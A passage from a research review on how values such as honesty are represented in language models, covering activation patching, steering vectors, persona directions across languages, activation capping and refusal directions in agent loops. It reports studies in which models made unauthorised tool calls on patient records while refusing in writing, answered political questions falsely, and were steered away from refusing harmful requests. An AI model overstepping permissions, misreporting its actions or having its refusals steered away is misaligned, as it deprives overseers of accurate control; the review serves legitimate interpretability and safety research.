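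Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. In the task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to someone, and the model must complete the sentence with "Mary". Replacing all the activations inside one layer's MLP (a block that processes each token separately) with those from a sentence with the names in the other order strengthened the model's preference for the right name by 8%. Swapping only the activations along a single direction that DAS had learned within the same block weakened the preference by 46.7%. When they removed the part of that direction that had no effect on the block's output, the swap weakened the preference by only 13.5%.

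Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test also rejects genuine directions. In the three-unit network, the direction of the third unit partly overlaps with combinations that leave the output unchanged. Removing that overlap and repeating the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit fails the test even though it carries the signal. They also note that the learned direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and treat this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues consider preference a better measure than the final answer, because several parts of a model often contribute to the same decision and none of them can change the answer alone.

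Wu and colleagues are right that the test can reject a genuine direction, but the one-trait claim is about what drives disclosure in ordinary chats. A dormant pathway might be useful for controlling the model, but it would be no evidence that the model uses that pathway on its own to disclose errors.

### When a part does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest a simpler comparison, which is to swap the whole state at the same place. This involves no learning, and they treat its effect as what the model itself produces there. If a state consists of perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up to approximately the effect of swapping the whole. So if swapping the whole state shifts the log-odds of an answer by 1 and swapping along a learned direction shifts them by 3, swapping the rest of the state must shift them by about −2. The learned direction's larger effect doesn't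 mean that it represents the concept more purely.

Swapping a learned direction very often has a larger effect than swapping the whole state. In one film review, swapping the whole state at the verb, at layer 10 of a small Qwen model, had 9% of the effect of replacing the entire review, while swapping only a direction learned by DAS had 86%. Across six small models and 78 tasks, learned directions had significantly larger effects than the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. The usual training objective keeps rewarding the direction for making the desired answer more likely. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of swapping the whole state at the same place, most of the excess disappeared.

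A direction can be genuine even if swapping it alone has a larger effect than swapping the whole state. In the residual stream of GPT-2 small, swapping a learned direction weakened the preference for the right name by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state, and Makelov and colleagues judge from further tests that this direction is genuine. For disclosure, the comparison should start with two English chats. If the source chat is in Swahili, the rest of its state also carries the language, so swapping the whole state might have a weak effect because the languages clash.

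### Flexible maps and single swaps

DAS usually uses only rotations, which are linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, arbitrarily complex maps can match any network to any algorithm. On the task with Mary and John, their maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. High accuracy with a sufficiently flexible map can therefore come from the map itself, even if the model doesn't implement the hypothesized algorithm.

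Linear maps avoid this result, but using them assumes that the model stores the value linearly. A researcher who finds a shared disclosure subspace should therefore run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the search succeeds there too, the success comes from the search method rather than from anything the model learned. The researcher can also test swaps in contexts not used in the search, because a map that has memorised the English examples is unlikely to work in Swahili.

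Another difficulty is that most studies swap activations at only one place at a time. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that such swaps generally can't reveal whether an effect stays the same when another part of the model changes. Suppose the disclosure swap raises the disclosure rate from 0.2 to 0.7 when the model is the default assistant. Researchers then also swap in an earlier state that makes the model play the gruff purser, and the disclosure swap now raises the rate only from 0.1 to 0.2. The effect has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 10, which researchers can only discover by running all four combinations of the two swaps.

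Kadu and colleagues ran the four combinations on two connected parts of the mechanism that GPT-2 small uses to pick the right name. Changing the earlier part altered the later part's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. This result, which they call exploratory, is encouraging for patching, but it comes from a narrow task in a small model. A value's effect could depend far more on the persona.

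### Steering where the answer cannot be decoded

Researchers can also miss a real cause because their reading tool can't detect it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without any examples in the prompt. Each vector was the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts with correct examples and on prompts with wrong ones. The study covered 6 models and 12 tasks, with 8 wordings of each task.

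To check whether the answer was readable, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations at each earlier layer. In base Llama 3.1 8B, steering with the best vector for capitals gave the right answer 88% of the time. Without steering, the right answer was among the logit lens's top ten tokens in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer. By his thresholds, steering worked where the logit lens failed in 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, and the logit lens worked where steering failed in 3.

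Nadaf used the logit lens to check for the answer, such as "Paris", but the vector seems to carry an instruction, such as "name the capital". A trained probe might well have decoded that instruction, but Nadaf did not train one. So the study shows only that a direction can steer a model when the logit lens can't decode the answer. A disclosure direction could likewise work without making "sorry" or "mistake" show up in the logit lens.

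Nadaf also tested whether vectors made from one wording worked with the other seven. In base Llama, accuracy for plurals was 85% with the original wording and 89% with the others. For translation into Spanish, it fell from 83% to 66%. The cosine similarity between the vectors for two wordings barely predicted this transfer, explaining at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation than the task alone. A disclosure direction from Swahili chats might therefore steer English chats well even if its cosine similarity with the English direction were low.

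## Do describing a value, answering a questionnaire and choosing draw on the same direction?

The contexts in the running example differ in task as well as in language and setting. In the questionnaire, the model only describes itself, whereas in the expenses chat it has an error to disclose or conceal. A direction computed from questionnaire answers might have no influence on what the model does in the chat.

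### Recognising, professing and acting

A model recognises honesty when it detects that a text is about honesty, such as a story about a cashier who returns a lost purse. It professes honesty when it describes itself as honest, as in the questionnaire. It acts honestly when it discloses the error. Pretraining rewards recognition however the model itself behaves, because predicting the next word of a novel about a swindler requires keeping track of who is lying. This is one reason a feature that can be read from the model's activations need not affect what it tells users.

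*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) sorts features inside language models by whether they are more sensitive to the input or have more effect on the output, and only some of them are useful for steering. Even a clear signal may be poor for steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) measured how far apart the activations of positive and negative examples were for 50 behaviours, and found no meaningful relation between this distance and how strongly the resulting vector brought out the behaviour.

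### From definitions to dilemmas

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction learned from abstract descriptions of a value also works on concrete events and choices. They studied ten values, including integrity, courage and equality, in six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each value they used 800 short passages, half about the value and half unrelated to it. GPT-4o scored every word from 0 to 6 for how strongly it brings the value to mind, and they trained a linear probe to predict these scores from the models' activations.

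They then applied each probe, unchanged, to new descriptions, to stories about concrete events, and to texts the models wrote about stories containing a decision. In Qwen3-8B, the integrity probe's average score on integrity texts was 0.38 for descriptions, 0.22 for events and 0.37 for decisions. When either the probe or the text was for another value, the highest scores were 0.30, 0.16 and 0.25. Across the six models, the highest mismatched score was on average 20% to 32% lower than the matching score.

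The scores on events show that recognition carries over from definitions to stories, which need not name the value. The scores on decisions are further evidence about recognition rather than about decisions, because the prompt asked the model to analyse each story "only from the perspective of human-value", so the probe was applied to a short essay about values.

Zhang and colleagues also steered the models using the probes' weights. Steering changed whether a model judged an event relevant to the value, and which action it chose in a dilemma, such as one between a treasure hunt and a piano class. It did not change whether the model judged an abstract description relevant, even though the steering direction came from such descriptions.

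The researchers suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors, but a ceiling effect could also explain the result. The models already judged nearly every description clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant, which left little room for change. For events and dilemmas, by contrast, the researchers had removed the cases where the model leaned strongly one way.

The effect on choices may come from a direction that favours option A or agreement, rather than from values. The prompt that generated the dilemmas always made A the option that reflects the value, and for events "Yes" always counted as the relevant answer, so such a direction would pass both tests. Some of the steered answers look like agreement alone. In one story, a scientist's work is driven by ego and "not by courage". Without steering, Qwen3-8B answered that the story doesn't relate to courage. With steering, it answered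 that it does, on the grounds that the text contrasts courage with ego.

In a further test, the model judged whether someone else's behaviour was reasonable rather than choosing how to act itself. Zhang and colleagues also set the steering strength separately for each value, model and task, so we can't compare the effect on judgements with the effect on choices. Their study is good evidence that recognition is general, but weak evidence that recognition and action share a direction.

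### Descriptions, dialogues and stories

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, compared three ways of getting a model to portray an evil character, one who seeks to harm or manipulate people. In the description format, the prompt describes a malicious man called Alex and begins a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". In the dialogue format, the model writes Alex's next line in a conversation, and in the narration format, it continues a story. They computed a difference-in-means direction from each format in two base models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B. In both models, every pair of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5.

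Some of this difference may be noise. In OLMo-3, 72% of the description pairs were clear and coherent enough to use, compared with 28% for narration and 14% for dialogue, so the dialogue direction was estimated from far fewer examples. When the researchers repeated the extraction with a different judge model, the new directions had cosines of 0.93 to 0.99 with the original directions from the same format. But the repeat used the same prompts, so these figures probably overstate how reliable the directions are.

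Steering with a direction from one format still changed the model's responses in the others. The table shows the effect in Apertus-8B on a judge's ratings of evil from 0 to 100, with the standard deviation across answers.

| Direction made from | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 25.9 ± 32.0 | 14.5 ± 25.3 | 14.8 ± 28.0 |
| Dialogues | 12.7 ± 25.4 | 18.6 ± 26.4 | 5.3 ± 17.0 |
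| Narration | 23.0 ± 29.9 | 11.1 ± 22.1 | 21.3 ± 28.7 |

The fair comparison is between directions tested on the same kind of text, as within a column of a transfer matrix. On dialogues, the description direction had an effect of 14.5, which is 78% of the dialogue direction's 18.6. By this measure, transfer ranged from 25% for the dialogue direction tested on narration to 89% for the narration direction tested on descriptions.

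The standard deviations exceed the means because steering affects some answers far more than others. If four answers in ten rose by 65 points and the rest stayed the same, the mean would be 26 and the standard deviation about 32, much like the top left cell. Small differences between cells therefore mean little. With 200 answers per cell (20 prompts with ten answers each, the study's usual design), the gap between 14.5 and 18.6 has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Answers to the same prompt are probably similar, which would make the true uncertainty larger. In OLMo-3, the narration direction even had a larger effect on dialogues than the dialogue direction did (25.5 compared with 18.8).

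Low similarity and partial transfer can easily occur together. If the description direction is (1, 1, 0) and the dialogue direction is (1, 0, 1), their cosine is again 0.5. If evil in dialogues depends only on the first number, both directions steer dialogues equally well. If it depends equally on the first and third numbers, the description direction has an effect of 1 and the dialogue direction an effect of 2. The cosine is the same in both cases, so only steering can show how much the two formats share of what drives the behaviour.

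The directions also produced somewhat different kinds of evil. In OLMo-3, harm as a means to an end was the most common kind throughout, but the description direction produced more retaliation for wounded pride, while the dialogue direction produced more harm in the name of an ideal. In Apertus, the dialogue direction produced sadism and retaliation for wounded pride instead, so the format alone doesn't determine the kind of evil.

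This is reasonable evidence that the three formats draw on a shared component, along with components specific to individual formats. But it covers only one trait, and only portrayal, because the model writes about a fictional character in all three formats and neither base model has been trained to be an assistant with conduct of its own.

### Words and money in games

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) compared what a steered model said with what it chose. They made an altruism direction from Qwen 2.5-7B's responses to 50 moral dilemmas under instructions that encouraged either altruism or self-interest. They then steered the model while it played simple economic games and explained its decisions. In the Dictator Game, where one player decides how much of $100 to give to another, the average gift rose from $15 without steering to $55 at a steering strength of 3. The model's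 use of the word "kind" also rose, from 0.02 to 1.1 times per response.

In the Apology Game, the model decides how much to pay a player who lost $100 because of it. As the steering strength rose from 0 to 5, a judge model's ratings of altruism tripled, but the payments rose by 50%. This is weak evidence that steering affects what the model says more than what it chooses, because payments were capped at $100, so an average that started above $33 could not have tripled. Strengths above 3 also made the responses less coherent.

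For forgiveness, the model's words and choices moved in opposite directions. In one game, the model could send money to a player who had previously returned nothing, and any amount it sent would triple. Steering towards forgiveness raised the judge's ratings but lowered the amount the model sent. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent cautious sums of around $30, whereas the unsteered model tended to sympathise with the other player and focus on the potential gains. The same reversal appeared when the model could punish a player for taking too much and when it chose between partners.

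The direction would predict the model's choices poorly even if those choices measure prudence rather than forgiveness. People can forgive someone and still decline to invest with them, so sending less money need not mean the model is less forgiving. But someone who read only the steered model's words would expect it to send more.

Sun and Zhang also made directions for how altruistic or forgiving the model expects *others* to be. These changed the model's predictions about the other player more than the directions for its own behaviour did. At least in this small model, "I am generous" and "other people are generous" seem to have partly separate representations.

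### Questionnaire answers and risky choices

In these games, the model explained its choice in the same response, so its words and its decision could influence each other. Questionnaires are given separately from the choice, and the answers often don't match the model's behaviour. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that the values models declared on a questionnaire only weakly matched those they showed when choosing between actions, and the same was true of people. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared models before and after instruction tuning. Tuning changed both their questionnaire answers and the values in the text they generated, but the two changes had an average cosine similarity of −0.10.

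Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, looked for this gap inside four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured choices with two games. In one the model decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other how many times to pump a balloon. Going further in either game brings more reward but risks losing it. They measured self-description with a general personality questionnaire and one about risky activities. They applied each direction to the same layers, at the same strength, in the games and the questionnaires.

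The directions came from four kinds of data: task instructions such as "Flip as many cards as possible", the model's own choices without any instruction, descriptions of risk-takers, and broad personality profiles that never mention risk. The direction from the model's choices contrasts card layouts on which it tended to turn over many cards with those on which it turned over few. The table gives the median effects, in standard deviations of the effects of random directions. An effect had to exceed 3.5 to count.

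| Direction made from | Effect on choices | Effect on questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering with directions derived from personality profiles and descriptions of risk-takers changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire. It changed choices in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and game, even when the steering was stronger.

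Directions derived from task instructions seemed to influence both what the model professed and how it acted, but the phrase "as many cards as possible" also refers to large numbers. Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions for such shortcuts, including quantities, task wording and response format. The task-instruction directions then kept only 32% of their effect on choices, compared with 74% for directions derived from the model's own choices. The only apparent link between professing and acting was therefore mostly a preference for larger numbers.

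They also added a choice direction and a questionnaire direction together. When they reversed the questionnaire direction, 69% to 89% of the combinations, depending on the model, moved reported and actual risk-taking in opposite directions. A model steered this way can describe itself as more cautious while it takes more risks. This shows that intervention can separate reported from actual risk-taking, but not that they separate without it.

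These are single decisions in models of modest size, but a larger model shows signs of a similar limit. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) derived personality directions in Llama 3.3 70B from the questionnaire answers it gave while playing 406 fictional characters. Steering along an extraversion direction changed which statements the model picked to describe itself. It had no observable effect when the prompt also described an extroverted character, and it changed open-ended answers little, though the researchers judged those only by inspection.

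Directions made from words about a value sometimes change choices, as in the Dictator Game. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) also reports value vectors that steer answers to both questionnaires and written dilemmas. This may be because the options in these tests display the value. A gift of $55 is recognisably generous, so a direction for generous text can make the model favour it, whereas turning over 12 cards in the card game isn't labelled as bold. Researchers could test this explanation by describing the card game's options in openly risk-related language.

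If this explanation is right, a questionnaire direction for disclosure should work best when a user asks whether the model would admit a mistake. It should work much less well when the model has to notice an incorrect total and nothing in the conversation presents this as a question of honesty. To change that behaviour, a developer should start from chats in which the model disclosed or concealed an error. The resulting direction may still be narrow. In the study by Kocielnik and colleagues, directions made from the model's choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other.

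## Is a value represented the same way in different languages?

A questionnaire and a chat differ in so many ways that a difference between their directions is hard to interpret. A chat and its translation are more closely matched. Researchers can give a model the same chat in English and Swahili, with the same user, receipts and wrong total, and test whether the same feature makes it disclose the error in both. Nobody seems to have run this test on disclosure, but related studies cover moral judgements, cultural values and the assistant's overall character.

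### Judgements change with the language

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, gave the model Mistral-7B a dilemma about a county governor who could approve a resort that would bring growth but might damage wildlife habitats. The model rated how much approving the project resembled its own choice, from 0 to 4. It answered 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian. Xu and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how much the answers usually differ between languages.

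*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One set of dilemmas included human majority judgements collected separately in each language. The models matched these judgements best in English, with an F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of 0.75, compared with 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

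A model that gave identical answers in all six languages could still match some communities' judgements better than others, so these scores alone don't show that the models judge differently in different languages. But the scores also varied on three translated benchmarks, where the correct answers stayed the same, so some of the models' answers must have changed. Part of the reason may be that the models understand Hindi less well than English, which would be a difference in ability rather than in values.

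The models' written reasoning seems to vary less across languages. Farid and colleagues had a second model label the ethical frameworks in explanations by Qwen3.5-27B. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges actions by their consequences, was the most common in every language except Hindi, where reasoning from duty came first. This finding rests mainly on one model. It also covers only written explanations, and a model could give similar reasons for decisions it reaches in different ways.

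Translation can also change a prompt's content. In *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (2026), four models were more sycophantic in Hindi than in English, three of them significantly so. But when one model was given literal translations instead of culturally adapted ones, its sycophancy stayed near the English level. The sample was too small to settle whether the adaptation caused the increase. A difference between the internal directions found for a value in English and in Hindi could likewise come from the prompts' content rather than their language.

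### The Assistant Axis

The most detailed comparison of languages concerns the default assistant, the character people usually mean when they call a model honest. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates this character from the others the model can play. They had three models answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. One question asked how the character views people who take credit for others' work. A judge model checked whether each answer was in character, and the researchers averaged the activations from the accepted answers to get one vector per character. The Assistant Axis is the mean activation when the model answers as the default assistant, minus the mean of the vectors for characters it played fully.

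Directions for traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" point towards the assistant end of the axis, while those for "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic" point the other way. Steering along the axis also changes behaviour. When asked to act as an economist, Qwen3-32B normally still introduced itself as a language model, but when Lu and colleagues steered it away from the assistant end, it named São Paulo as its birthplace. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

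The axis combines many traits, so it is only indirect evidence about any one value. Two languages could have the same direction for honesty but different axes if the axes differed only in formality or warmth.

### Thirty-one axes in one model

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted a separate axis from Qwen3-32B for each of 31 languages. They used 30 of the characters and 50 of the questions, which GPT-5.6 Sol translated from English. At layer 32, halfway through the model, cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743.

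The similarity rose with a language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a large archive of web text (rank correlation 0.774). The table also shows results from a second method, which contrasts the assistant with just five characters from the far end of the axis.

| Share of web pages | Mean similarity to English | Second method | Answers fully in character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | 0.846 | 0.918 | 82% |
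| 0.1% to 1% | 0.777 | 0.860 | 68% |
| Under 0.1% | 0.577 | 0.713 | 38% |

The two methods give the same order but different gap sizes, so 0.378 partly depends on how Yoo and colleagues built the axis. Two other models showed the same trend, Gemma 2 27B strongly (0.834) and Llama 3.3 70B less strongly (0.482).

Noise in the extraction explains little of the gap. Two independent English runs had a cosine similarity of 0.969, and two Swahili runs 0.886. With the correction for unreliable extraction, the similarity between English and Swahili becomes

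0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.41

For noise to explain the whole gap, the two Swahili runs would have needed a similarity of only about 0.15.

However, the correction covers only errors that change from run to run. If a translated prompt is clumsy or slightly wrong, a second run with the same prompt will repeat the problem. No human checked the translations, and their quality probably falls with a language's share of the web, as the similarity does. Wording can matter a lot, as it did for Noël's directions for recognising tests. The Assistant Axis seems more robust, at least in English, where the axis from 30 characters and 50 questions had a similarity of 0.964 with the one from the full set. Making an axis from a second, independent Swahili translation would show whether it is also robust in Swahili.

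Yoo and colleagues tested several other explanations. The model stayed in character less often in languages with little web text, which left fewer answers to average, but the correlation was still 0.774 when they kept every answer. Similarity of vocabulary to English made no significant difference once they accounted for web share, but the number of tokens per character did. Models split words from rare languages into more tokens, and averaging over them may blur the axis. Tokens per character and web share each predicted the similarity when the other was held constant, so some of the gap may have more to do with how words are split than with the character the model plays.

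The link with web share fits Körner and colleagues' finding that, for nouns, a language's alignment with the shared representation depended on its share of the training data. But *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that grammatical mechanisms transfer best between languages of similar type, and that the amount of training data has little effect.

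The 31 axes also have much in common. Yoo and colleagues used a tool that estimates which words a direction makes the model more likely to write. The first word was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages, and "subsidies" in Swahili.

### The Chinese exception

Chinese has one of the largest shares of web text in the study, but its axis had a similarity of 0.621 with the English axis, the lowest of any language with over 1% of web pages. The Chinese axis had an average similarity of 0.509 with the remaining 29 axes, which averaged 0.785 with one another.

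Qwen's developer is Chinese, so the training data probably contain even more Chinese text than the web share suggests. The amount of text therefore can't fully explain the exception. The Chinese axis is also the longest of the 31, at 28.25 compared with 23.17 for English. This means the default assistant differs from the other characters more in Chinese than in any other language, and in a different way.

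Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant is also partly defined by rule-following, since Qwen3 models refuse some politically sensitive questions in Chinese or answer them falsely. Their evidence is that "adherence" appears among the words most associated with the assistant end of the Chinese axis. This is very weak evidence, because sexual words from other languages rank above it on the same list. A better test would compare the Chinese and English axes in a model trained the same way on political topics in both languages.

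### Thresholds set in English

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to keep models in their default character. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum τ for how far an activation h extends along the axis v, which they scale to length 1:

h′ = h + max(τ − h·v, 0)v

If the threshold τ is 9, capping leaves an English activation with a score of 10 unchanged and raises a Swahili activation's score from 7 to 9. In Qwen3-32B, capping at the middle to late layers made harmful role-play much less common without reducing performance on standard English tests.

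Yoo and colleagues applied the English thresholds to the default assistant's average activation in each language. The average was above the thresholds only in English and below them in the other 30 languages. It was generally further below in languages with a smaller share of web text. A safeguard that leaves ordinary English replies alone would therefore tend to alter ordinary replies in every other language tested.

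Yoo and colleagues conclude that the default assistant is closer to role-play in languages with less web text, but a fixed vector that marks each language could shift that language's scores by the same amount for every character. Comparing scores within a language avoids this problem. Yoo and colleagues could measure the distance along the English axis from the default assistant to harmful role-play in eight languages. It averaged 0.080 of the typical activation length for languages with the most web text and 0.057 for those with the least. This supports their conclusion, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

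### Values that carry over

Other studies found that languages share more of a value's representation. Xu and colleagues wrote dilemmas for twelve values from a Chinese framework, including integrity, equality and patriotism. Each dilemma had one option that upheld the value and one that went against it. They computed the difference in mean activations between the two kinds of option in Chinese, then used it to steer the models in five other languages. In all five, the models gave higher ratings to the options that upheld the values.

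The models rated only the option that upheld the value, so a direction for agreeing, or for giving high numbers, would produce the same result. Asking them to rate the other option too, or steering with a vector for an unrelated value, would expose such a direction. Xu and colleagues report neither check for the transfer between languages. The vectors also improved open-ended answers on a Chinese safety benchmark, which a preference for high numbers couldn't explain, but that test involved no change of language.

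*Personality Vector* (2025) is more relevant to the developer who hopes that retraining on English chats will also change the Swahili ones. The researchers trained a model on English dialogues that expressed a personality trait, then added the resulting change in its weights to Korean and Chinese models. Both models' personalities shifted in the intended direction. But Korean and Chinese have far more training text than Swahili, so the developer would still have to test Swahili separately.

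*Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares each language's sentiment direction with one made from several languages together, and reports cosine similarities of 0.94 to nearly 1, even for Javanese, which has little web text. Including a language in the combined direction raises its similarity to that direction. For example, five directions with similarities of 0.4 to one another would each have a similarity of 0.72 to their average. But 0.94 is well above that, so the direction separating positive from negative sentiment is probably much the same in these languages.

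Ivanova (2026) found in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that directions for refusing harmful requests are largely shared among languages in which a model has strong safety training, and are weaker in other languages.

### Why steering can transfer across a wide angle

Yoo and colleagues steered the model in nine languages, including Swahili, using either the English axis or the language's own, and measured how often it helped with harmful requests. Each language's own axis usually had a larger effect, but the average difference was only about two percentage points. That difference is small given how far apart the axes can be. The English and Swahili axes have a cosine similarity of 0.41, which corresponds to an angle of about 66°.

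The English and Swahili directions could each combine a shared component with one specific to the language. The directions made from descriptions and dialogues could be similar, with a shared component and one specific to the type of text. If only the shared component affects behaviour, the English and Swahili directions can steer the model equally well despite the angle between them.

This account also predicts that the average of directions from five other languages should steer the model better in a given language than that language's own direction. Averaging keeps the part the directions share and shrinks their local parts, which are unrelated to one another. If the directions have length 1 and similarities of 0.4 to one another, each moves the activation by 0.63 along the shared part, while their average, scaled to length 1, moves it by 0.88.

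In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) ran almost exactly this test, but for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm rather than values. They computed directions in six languages by contrasting figurative sentences with literal image captions, then used them to steer four models as they continued other captions. In English, Qwen3-8B wrote the intended figure of speech 10.2% of the time without steering, 21.9% with the English direction, and 29.8% with the average of the other languages' directions. The rate was 8.6% when they steered with the English direction after removing its component along that average.

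Across all models and languages, the average direction did at least as well as the language's own direction in 15 of 24 cases, while the remainder did worse in all 24. The shared part therefore accounts for most of the performance of a language's own direction, at least in the languages where the average matched or beat it. The average never did so for Bengali, which suggests that the language-specific part matters more there.

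The languages may share something broader than any one figure of speech. Directions for other figures of speech also helped, and the contrast with image captions could produce a direction for literary style in general.

Failed steering in a language is weak evidence that the feature is missing, as results for Bengali also show. With Qwen3-8B, directions made from Bengali raised the rate in other languages by an average of 18.9 percentage points, but directions from other languages had almost no effect on Bengali text. The model also rarely wrote figurative Bengali when asked (20.8% of the time, compared with 61.1% for another model). It could represent the difference between figurative and literal Bengali better than it could write figurative Bengali. If steering fails to produce a disclosure in Swahili, researchers should first check whether the model can write one on request.

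The angle between two directions is a poor guide to whether steering will transfer. Zeng and colleagues, studying text and images, found only a moderate rank correlation (0.38) between cosine similarity and how well steering transferred. The angle is also a poor guide to whether probes that read a value will transfer. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that transfer between personas although their weights barely align.

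Alternatively, the model may make some decisions in a representation close to English, whatever language it is writing. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) reports experiments that steered models towards sentences containing a particular word. Vectors made from English generally worked better than vectors made from the output language, which the researchers take as evidence that the models choose such words in English first. If decisions about disclosure work this way, an English direction would affect the decision itself, while the Swahili direction would also contain much that concerns only phrasing. That would support the one-trait claim, despite the wide angle between the two directions.

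Two languages can use the same part of activation space in different ways. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes models that learned arithmetic in two languages. Both languages relied on nearly the same subspace for the answers, but when the models had learned only addition, the representations of the same number in the two languages matched no better than chance. Similarly, English and Swahili chats could share a subspace for deciding whether to disclose an error, but the activation that leads the model to admit the error in one language could lead it to stay silent in the other. Swapping in the activation from a Swahili chat where the model disclosed its error would reveal this, because it would make the model less likely to admit its error in English.

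## Does a value direction found in chat still work when the model acts as an agent?

Sorting a folder of invoices as an agent differs from an ordinary chat much more than a chat translated into Swahili does. The agent's prompt describes a role, rules for using tools, and the tools themselves, usually in JSON, a data format for software. The model has to write its actions in a fixed form that a program can execute. It then reads the results and acts again, often for a dozen steps or more. By the time it writes the status report, the text about the overwritten file may be thousands of tokens back. The model can also show a value, or fail to, in how it uses a tool as well as in what it tells the user.

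Most experiments on this question study refusals of harmful requests, which are easier to score than disclosures of mistakes.

### Declining in words and acting through a tool

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools for regulated fields such as finance and drug trials. They then prompted the models to fetch data they had no permission to use, such as patient records. They checked every tool call with a fixed rule and separately checked the model's final message for a refusal. Even when the system prompt told the model to verify that each action was authorised, 219 of about 4,500 runs combined a forbidden tool call with a written refusal. This combination was most common in GPT-5.2 when the prompt encouraged it to use tools. It had made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs (79%) in which it refused in writing,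 compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These cases look like two separate habits, one for text and one for tools, but they could also come from a single concern for privacy that took effect late. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text only after all the tool calls had finished, so a model could have fetched the records, seen what they contained, and then declined to pass them on. That is harder to believe of the runs in which GPT-5.2 blacked out personal data in its reply but put the real values into its tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models choose text and tool calls through partly separate pathways, but they call this a hypothesis because they measured only behaviour.

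Their data also contain a confound for extracting a direction from agent runs. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs and the other models in 21% to 33%. But Claude used no tools in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, the avoidance rate for all six models was only 11% to 24%. A direction computed from "safe" and "unsafe" runs might track reluctance to use tools rather than the value.

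### The same vector in chat and in agent work

Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, tested directly whether a direction from chat still steers an agent. The refusal direction was the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless chat requests. Pinto then gave each model the same test requests in two settings. One was an ordinary chat. The other was a ReAct loop, a common agent format in which the model alternates between written thoughts, tool calls and the results of those calls. The tool always returned the same value, so its answers could not explain a difference between runs. Pinto steered against refusal in both settings and divided the drop in refusals in agent work by the drop in chat:

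T = Δ_agent / Δ_chat

If T is 1, steering has the same effect in both settings. The table gives the results for about 200 requests per model.

| Model | T | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.00 | 1.68 to 2.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.41 | 1.14 to 1.77 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.26 | 0.96 to 1.66 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.24 | 0.99 to 1.55 |
| Starling-7B | 1.14 | 0.92 to 1.43 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.43 | 0.29 to 0.60 |

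The chat direction also worked when the models acted as agents, in all six models, but a developer could not have predicted from the chats how well it would work. The change in strength also depends on the behaviour. In a larger test on Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal direction had a ratio of 1.45 and a sycophancy direction had a ratio of 0.78. The interval for sycophancy includes 1, so that direction may not have weakened, but the difference between the two ratios is significant.

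When Pinto added the parts of the agent prompt one at a time in Qwen2.5-7B, the instructions to format output as thoughts, actions and observations accounted for the whole increase. The role description, tool descriptions and real tool results made no detectable difference, so longer prompts and tool results seem not to be the cause. Steering only until the first tool result arrived reproduced 88% of the full effect, and steering only afterwards reproduced none.

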